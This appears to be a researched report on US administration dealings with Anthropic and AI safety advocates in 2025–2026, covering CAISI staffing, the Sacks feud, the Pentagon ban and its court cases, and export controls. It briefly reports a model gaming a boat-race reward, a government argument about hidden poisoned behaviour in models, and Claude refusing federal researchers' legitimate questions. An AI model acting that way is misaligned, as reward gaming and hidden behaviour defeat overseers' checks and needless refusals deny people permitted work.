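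The main disagreement is over who decided to drop Burns. Two newspapers with their own sources reported that the White House did, while Commerce presented the decision as its own. The newspapers' version is more plausible because it explains why a department would drop a candidate it had just hired. But Commerce announced its new choice, Chris Fall, on the same Thursday, which favours its account because departments rarely find a laboratory director within hours. Officials may have been considering Fall for some time, or they may have settled on him that week once they knew that Burns had to leave.

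The White House had a reasonable argument available for refusing Burns, who had recently worked at Anthropic. CAISI tests the models of Anthropic and its competitors, and a competitor might doubt results from someone who had just left Anthropic. But nobody in the administration made this argument publicly, and the reports mention no objection to Burns having worked at OpenAI, whose models CAISI also tests. Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, according to Ball, while Sacks had been able to keep investments in the industry whose policy he directed. The cases differ, since Sacks was a part-time adviser and Burns would have run a laboratory, but it is hard to believe that a general concern about conflicts of interest explains both decisions.

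The feud with Anthropic explains them better. The Pentagon had by then declared the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. But that same month, while the White House turned away a former Anthropic employee, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

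If the newspaper reports are right, Burns lost the post because he had worked for Anthropic, rather than because of anything he had said about regulation. None of the reports mentions his opinions on AI risk, and he was a researcher rather than a campaigner. His case is the clearest evidence that a connection with Anthropic could keep someone out of office. Evidence that a belief in severe AI risks could do the same would have to come from other cases, such as the rejection of a safety researcher who came from a university or Google.

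The two kinds of exclusion overlap. Anthropic employs many of the people who know how to test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour, so a government that refuses to hire its former staff has fewer experts to choose from. Ball, who had no reason to embarrass Trump, wrote that Burns had moved across the country for the job and that his country had rewarded him with "a punch in the face". He called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal". Three months later, Kratsios told Congress that it was hard to attract such experts to CAISI on government pay. Another researcher who had to sell a house and give up stock to take a job there would also have to consider what had happened to Burns.

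### Chris Fall and the acting director

Fall was a politically safer choice and well qualified. He had a doctorate in neuroscience and had taught at the University of Illinois at Chicago. He then spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and three at the White House science office, where he worked on defence programmes. During Trump's first term he directed the Energy Department's Office of Science. He came to CAISI from MITRE, a technical research non-profit, where he had been vice president for applied sciences for nearly four years, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

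Fall's career was in managing science, much of it for defence, and he was not known for work on AI safety. His background fits the administration's tendency to treat dangerous models as a national security problem. In June, after Commerce had restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fall held talks with the company's senior executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited by Financial Express.

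Fall resigned as director of CAISI on 20 July 2026, three months after his appointment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the news, and a Commerce spokesman confirmed it without giving a reason. An official later said the post had always been meant to be temporary, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce had not suggested this in April, when it announced Fall as CAISI's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Fall may have privately agreed to stay only a few months, but that would mean the department chose a temporary director in the same week that it turned away a man who had moved house for the job.

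Fall resigned a month after the halt in CAISI's publications. The administration was also arguing about Chinese models, and CAISI had done much of the government's testing of them. Either could have frustrated a director, but no source has said that it did. There is also no sign that Fall left because of his views on safety.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director. In a statement to The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026), Commerce said that Raman would "continue to oversee" CAISI, since it was already part of his agency. According to Stanciuc, the administration promised a permanent successor within weeks. Nearly 16 weeks later, on 8 November, CAISI still had no permanent director, and Raman was running it along with the rest of NIST.

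Straight Arrow News called Fall the third testing chief the administration had lost "in about a year", a count that presumably includes Kelly, who had left 17 months before him. The three departures had different causes. Kelly, a Biden appointee, left after the election, the White House removed the next director over his past employer, and Fall quit for reasons that nobody has explained. Only the removal bears directly on whether safety specialists could hold office. The vacancy after Fall also matters because CAISI was in a dispute with the White House, and an acting director with a whole agency to run has less time to defend a small unit.

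### Safety specialists inside the government

Burns's selection is evidence that part of the administration was willing to work with people from safety-minded companies. Commerce hired him even though his time at Anthropic was no secret and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company two months earlier. The officials who chose him either thought his expertise was worth the controversy or misjudged how the White House would react. A Commerce official later claimed that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the unit at around that time. If so, he may have wanted to avoid another surprise, though the official did not link the two events.

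Paul Christiano is the best example of a safety specialist who stayed. He was far better known than Burns for warning about AI catastrophe, but according to Transformer he was still at CAISI in July 2026, even after the White House had shown it would intervene in the unit's staffing. He had three advantages over Burns: he was already in his post when Trump took office, he worked below director level, and he had not come from Anthropic.

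The White House does not appear to have looked for experts in AI safety when it chose outsiders for its task force that autumn. According to Hindustan Times, the external participants listed were Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Rice has national security experience, but neither is known for AI safety research.

Junior posts are harder to check, because newspapers report when a director is dismissed but seldom when a department stops taking fellows. Under Biden, many of the advocates in government held junior posts, through programmes such as Horizon's. Comparing the number of Horizon fellows in federal departments in 2024 and 2026 would show more about the advocates' access to government jobs than the careers of three directors can.

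## Public disputes between officials and Anthropic

The feud that probably led to Collin Burns losing his job at CAISI began with a dispute over state laws. In the spring of 2025, the White House supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Anthropic lobbied against it. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that administration staff had come to see the company as an obstacle. One of his sources described a White House meeting where officials complained about the lobbying and about Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff. They were also annoyed that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

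Anthropic made some effort to repair relations. In June, after months of searching, it was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. But in September, two senior officials anonymously told Albergotti (2025), for *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, that hostility had deepened because Anthropic refused to let police contractors use its models for some tasks, including surveillance of Americans. A month later David Sacks, the White House AI czar, attacked the company under his own name.

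### October 2025

On 13 October Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He described a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, he wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He expected the technology to go very far and was "deeply afraid" of it. He wanted the public to force AI companies to release information about jobs, mental health and systems that misbehave, but he did not ask for licensing or a pause.

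Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

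On 15 October the columnist Dave Lee (2025) argued in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the company's principles had provoked the hostility. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use. Axios quoted him in *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) as saying that the company's own strategy was to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

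Others soon took sides. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and criticised an "AI safety industrial complex". Elon Musk, who runs the competitor xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, said Anthropic was "one of the good guys", and Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Nolan (2025) described these exchanges in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

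Amodei published his answer, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), on 21 October. He did not name Sacks. He quoted Vice President Vance approvingly on the need to maximise what is good about AI and minimise what is bad, then replied to the accusations one by one.

### Would the rules have favoured Anthropic?

Vance had made the regulatory capture argument in Paris without naming a company. Because Sacks named Anthropic, the argument can be checked against a particular law.

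The law is SB 53, a California act that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models. According to Amodei, it exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. So the law covers Anthropic and exempts start-ups, the reverse of what Sacks described.

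It is more plausible that SB 53 burdens some large competitors more than Anthropic. Anthropic already published a safety policy and long reports on its models, so the law required little new work from it. A large competitor that had published less would have more to do. This might include xAI, whose safety practices many advocates criticise, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. But publishing a safety protocol costs little for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, and it doesn't delay anyone's product. If Anthropic wanted to hold back its competitors, it could have found much more effective laws to support.

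Anthropic also can't have been "principally responsible" for the number of state AI laws. By Albergotti's count, state legislators introduced about 600 AI bills in 2024, and about 100 became law. The company helped defeat the proposed ten-year ban, so it bears some responsibility for the fact that states can still legislate. It shares that responsibility with the Senate, which rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

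Sacks again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in August 2026 on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. His guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly denied it. Nobody has produced a recording or a named witness, so the story is very weak evidence. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

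Sacks then made a better argument, that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait for testing and approval while Chinese developers carried on. This objection holds even if Anthropic's motives are pure, because large companies would still have to wait if small ones were exempt. But it applies only to an agency that approves models before release, which SB 53 did not create. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. That comparison is limited, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

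Sacks and Amodei do disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sacks thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralise, and accuses Amodei of thinking it is too powerful to distribute. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. A revenue threshold would exempt a small developer of such a model, but a rule based on the model's capabilities might not. The charge of regulatory capture deserves more attention here than over SB 53, because open-weight models compete directly with the ones Anthropic sells.

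The same suspicion applies to Sacks because he kept AI investments while in office. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but it does not say what they found.

### Did Clark and Amodei exaggerate the danger?

"Fear-mongering" could mean that Clark didn't believe what he wrote, or that he believed it and was wrong. There is good evidence that he believed it. In December 2016, before Anthropic existed, he and Amodei published an example from OpenAI of an AI system that was trained to play a boat-racing game and learned to drive in circles, repeatedly catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He used the same example in the 2025 speech to show how a system can pursue the wrong goal. After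 the exchange, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

Some safety advocates thought Anthropic's sincerity made matters worse. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that the company's employees were worried, but accused it of hypocrisy because its example made it look acceptable for everyone to build AI.

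It is harder to say whether the fear was well founded. Besides the boat, Clark offered two recent observations. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, showed more signs that the model could tell what it was and what situation it was in, and AI tools were writing useful parts of the code for their successors. He admitted that this was not yet self-improving AI, but wrote that such a system would "surely eventually" think for itself about how it wanted to be designed. Neither observation establishes this, or that the system has wishes, as the word "creature" suggests. Clark said his policy views did not depend on whether AI is conscious.

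According to Albergotti, Sacks expected gradual improvement in a competitive market. In October 2025 a reasonable person could have agreed with either man. By the following summer, some of Trump's senior aides, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, were alarmed about cyber attacks. An official told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's Mythos model had been a "red flashing light" inside the administration, and OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July added to the concern. Bessent and Wiles had no reason to help Anthropic's marketing, so their alarm makes it hard to dismiss warnings about hacking as a sales tactic. It doesn't confirm Clark's wider fears about systems with plans of their own, and Amodei's forecast about office jobs won't be settled until 2030.

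### Biden's staff and effective altruists' money

Anthropic had hired people from the Biden administration, as officials said, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra. Benjamin Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, became an adviser to the company. On 1 March 2026, Sacks agreed on X with Marc Andreessen's complaint that Biden had tried to centralise AI. He added, "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work," and answered, "Anthropic." The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI czar Sacks blasts Biden ties* (2026). Later that month, he called the company "a political operation" because it had hired experienced political operatives in Washington, Benzinga reported.

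Buchanan did disagree with the administration over policy. He had helped design Biden's restrictions on chip exports, and in 2025 he opposed Trump's deal to send advanced chips to the Gulf states. An official could fairly see him as defending the old policy from outside government. But Anthropic's policy staff also included people who had worked for Republicans, such as Benjamin Merkel and Mary Croghan. Amodei said every major AI company hired from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. Anthropic announced the council in August 2025, and it has 11 members, including a former senator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

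Republicans in Congress did not always treat service under Biden as disqualifying. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra, who had served under Biden, testified for Anthropic before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Pete Ricketts, a Republican (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

The second set of ties was to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety groups. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks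 that leaders of both parties recognised.

The funding exists, but it falls far short of proving Sacks's conclusion that the donors had created public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Two countries can differ for many reasons, and a poll of this kind can't separate them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors have not persuaded most people to share their fears.

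Baker later blamed Amodei personally for turning Americans against AI and fuelling opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that people didn't trust AI companies, and that the fairest criticism of his industry was that it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised.

### Politics in the models

Amodei also responded to an accusation that Anthropic's models were "uniquely" biased. He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which he said found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most competing models. He also cited a Stanford study from May in which users rated many other companies' models as more biased. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* presented his response as part of a reassurance to the administration.

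These studies count against the word "uniquely". They are weaker evidence about the models Anthropic was selling by October, since Sonnet 3.5 was already old and the Stanford study measured users' perceptions. For newer models, Amodei relied on the company's own tests. He conceded that no model is perfectly balanced and warned that anyone can pick out slanted answers. A company can be just as selective about which studies it mentions.

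The officials who had complained in September suspected Anthropic of a different kind of bias, enforcing its surveillance rule selectively for political reasons. Its policy did leave "domestic surveillance" undefined, while OpenAI's was more specific and prohibited only "unauthorized" monitoring. But the rule had long been in force, and the officials gave no example of Anthropic allowing another customer to do what it refused federal agencies.

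### Safety as a Democratic cause

Krishnan made the partisan charge most openly. According to Nolan's summary, he argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence and credibility. If the warnings are only complaints from people who lost an election, officials have no need to examine them, and any loss of access is an ordinary result of voting. Still, Krishnan was a serving White House adviser, and his public statement that these groups had lost influence supports the view that advocates had been sidelined, though he didn't say that anyone had excluded them.

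He also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Californian rules do reach widely, because most of the leading companies are based there. He advised the groups to talk to "people in the real world" who use and sell AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, thought Sacks was attacking the groups because the movement's growth worried him.

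Plenty of evidence contradicts the idea that AI safety is a Democratic project. The Future of Life Institute's comment on the AI Action Plan came from a man who had advised the Senate's Republican leader for 20 years. Amodei sided with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley against the administration on chip exports. He had also attended an energy summit with Trump in Pennsylvania, and Anthropic had publicly praised the Action Plan.

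Anthropic's federal contracts also fit poorly with the image of the company as a partisan enemy. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and agencies could buy Claude for $1. Anthropic told FedScoop that dozens of agencies had shown interest in the $1 offer. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had the same kind of Pentagon contract, and OpenAI and Google made similar cheap offers to civilian agencies. The contracts alone don't show that the government wanted Anthropic's advice. Sacks and Amodei both cited this business, Sacks as evidence that he wasn't persecuting Anthropic and Amodei as evidence that the company was loyal.

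Amodei had given the charge some support. He had publicly backed Kamala Harris for president and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". In January 2026 he said that letting advanced Nvidia chips go to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The journalist Derek Thompson later raised this remark in an interview with Clark.

### Companies that stayed on good terms

OpenAI is the best comparison, because Sam Altman had also warned of severe risks and had asked Congress for licensing. If such warnings were "fear-mongering", he was at least as guilty of it as Amodei. Yet OpenAI took part in the White House technology events from which Amodei was "noticeably absent", according to *New AI battle* (Axios, 2025). Altman repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump. The Wall Street Journal reported that Greg Brockman, another senior OpenAI executive, and his wife gave $25 million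 to Trump and his affiliated organisations.

The difference was clearest in February 2026, when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use ended in a ban. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon, and Altman said it contained the same two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, that Anthropic had wanted. Fortune (2026) could not determine how those limits fit with OpenAI's agreement to allow use for "any lawful purpose", so the terms may have differed more than Altman suggested. Even so, he could discuss the limits publicly without the administration treating him as an enemy.

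In late summer 2026, Google's Demis Hassabis also pitched White House officials on an industry-funded body to set standards and prevent harm. Trump did not agree to it after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected.

Given these cases, talking about catastrophe was probably not enough by itself to turn the administration against a company. Anthropic had also fought the ban on state AI laws and criticised the President's chip policy, and its chief executive had supported the President's opponent. Because Anthropic is the only company in that position, nobody can say which factor mattered most.

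### Insults and invitations

In late February 2026, Trump called the company "Leftwing nut jobs" when he told agencies to stop using its products, PBS reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. On 17 April, Wiles and Bessent met Amodei at the White House. A Trump adviser said Wiles had got involved to "hear Dario out", according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). By May the White House considered Anthropic's best models too powerful to ignore, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June Trump said the company was behaving responsibly and posed no threat to national security, Yellow reported in *The Two-Faced Trump Anthropic Policy The White House Won't Explain*.

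Officials kept meeting Anthropic, the company they had insulted most, after the October attacks. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties in Washington on 4 December 2025. Trump, Sacks and Krishnan were openly hostile to Anthropic or to the safety movement in their own statements, but none of them announced a rule against consulting safety advocates.

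Anthropic could recover from the insults because it had a model the government wanted. Non-profits that Krishnan counted as part of the "AI safety industrial complex" had nothing similar to offer, so the same hostility may have hurt them more. Confirming this would require invitations and visitor records for White House meetings on AI, or testimony from the organisers.

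## Government restrictions on Anthropic

In 2026 the government used its legal powers against Anthropic twice. In late February and early March, Trump and the Pentagon banned the company from federal work after a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. In June the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of Anthropic's most capable models. The Pentagon dispute is especially well documented because officials had to put their reasons in writing and then defend them in court.

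### The limits and the Pentagon's demand

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. She drew on emails between the two sides, sworn statements and the government's file on its decision. Most of the facts were undisputed.

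Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. The Pentagon's contract allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

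In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

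He based his argument about weapons on safety and his argument about surveillance mainly on civil liberties. Neither limit dealt with engineered pathogens or a model escaping its operators' control, the dangers AI safety advocates had spent most of their effort on in Washington.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had made his demand a general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A good argument for this is that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes some of that decision away from people voters can remove. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. If he described the proposal correctly, any commander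 would have had reason to object.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, which could bar it from defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because he was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

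### The ban

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, Trump posted on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and mocked its "defective altruism". He also announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that military suppliers could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as their own accounting.

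Government lawyers later interpreted the designation much more narrowly. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could use it under a general licence to write software for military systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Several civilian agencies complied within hours. The General Services Administration took Anthropic's models off its platform for federal employees, the personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company "ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

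The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after announcing the decision. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

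### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under both section 3252 of the defence code, which Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under FASCSA. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in California.

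On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). She made her final ruling in August.

| Anthropic's claim | The government's answer | Lin's decision |
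|---|---|---|
| The government retaliated against its speech, which the First Amendment protects | The dispute was about a contract, and the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept quiet | For Anthropic |
| It had no notice and no chance to respond, as the Fifth Amendment requires | It could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards | For Anthropic |
| Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from dealing with it | No law gave him that power, so he could not have meant the words literally | For Anthropic |
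| It did not fit the definition in section 3252, and the Pentagon skipped required steps | Judges should defer to the Pentagon on security, and any procedural errors were harmless | For Anthropic |
| Agencies had no lawful authority for their own bans | They were choosing among optional software products | For Anthropic against the Pentagon and eight other agencies |

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to give agencies such an order. It also lost against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

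To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest deterrence. Much of the evidence of motive came from Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the record did not mention a supply-chain risk before the disagreement became public.

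The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures anyway. Its lawyers damaged that defence by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. This implied that accepting Hegseth's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the measures.

The government's security argument had also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic said in sworn statements that a model does not change after delivery, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government then stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon had no specific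 reason to think Anthropic would.

Safety researchers would take the government's second argument more seriously than Lin did. Many believe that a developer could train hidden behaviour into a model and tests might miss it. But that possibility is a reason to distrust every developer's models, including those of the companies the Pentagon chose instead.

Hegseth had also skipped safeguards that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters without that explanation. The rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

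### The D.C. Circuit

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

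At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it in early June (MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

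On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) gives the majority's main reasons. Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable, and the judges resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Under FASCSA, it was enough that Claude could fail the military at a dangerous moment, whatever Anthropic intended. Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

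The majority relied on two incidents. In the first, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency. This appears to be a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which had stricter safeguards than Claude Gov, and Anthropic later fixed the problem. For the second, the majority cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Lin gave a milder account of what seems to be the same incident. She wrote that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software supplier, and that Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

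These incidents support the modest concern that a model with built-in safeguards may refuse a legitimate request. A military buyer should care about that, but the usual remedy is to test the model and reject it if it refuses too often, which the Pentagon could already do.

Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the laws involved. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's views that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), while Lin had accepted both over much the same events. The split does not follow party lines neatly, since George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson.

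### The cases in December 2026

The FASCSA designation remained in force at the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for contractors that rely on Claude. Lin's ruling still stopped civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but it did not require anyone to buy Claude.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the September ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.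 In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Observers expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling in California, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government's earlier appeal of her temporary March order had been on hold pending a ruling by the D.C. Circuit.

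### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter. Export controls usually apply to everyone who sells a listed item, but an is-informed letter lets Commerce tell one company directly that it needs a licence.

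The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who worked for Anthropic. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but a company that doesn't check its customers' nationality can't easily exclude only foreign nationals.

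Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the restrictions an unprecedented use of laws on transfers of sensitive technology, because Lutnick applied them to people who merely use a model. A customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer but not the model, so it is doubtful that anything else has been exported. This distinction may matter little for security, though. If a model can find a serious flaw in a bank's software, a foreign hacker benefits from using it whether or not he has a copy.

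Commerce did not publish the security concern behind the letter. The clearest public clue is in Lutnick's letter ending the controls, which refers to "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled technology will reach people or countries the government wants to keep it from.

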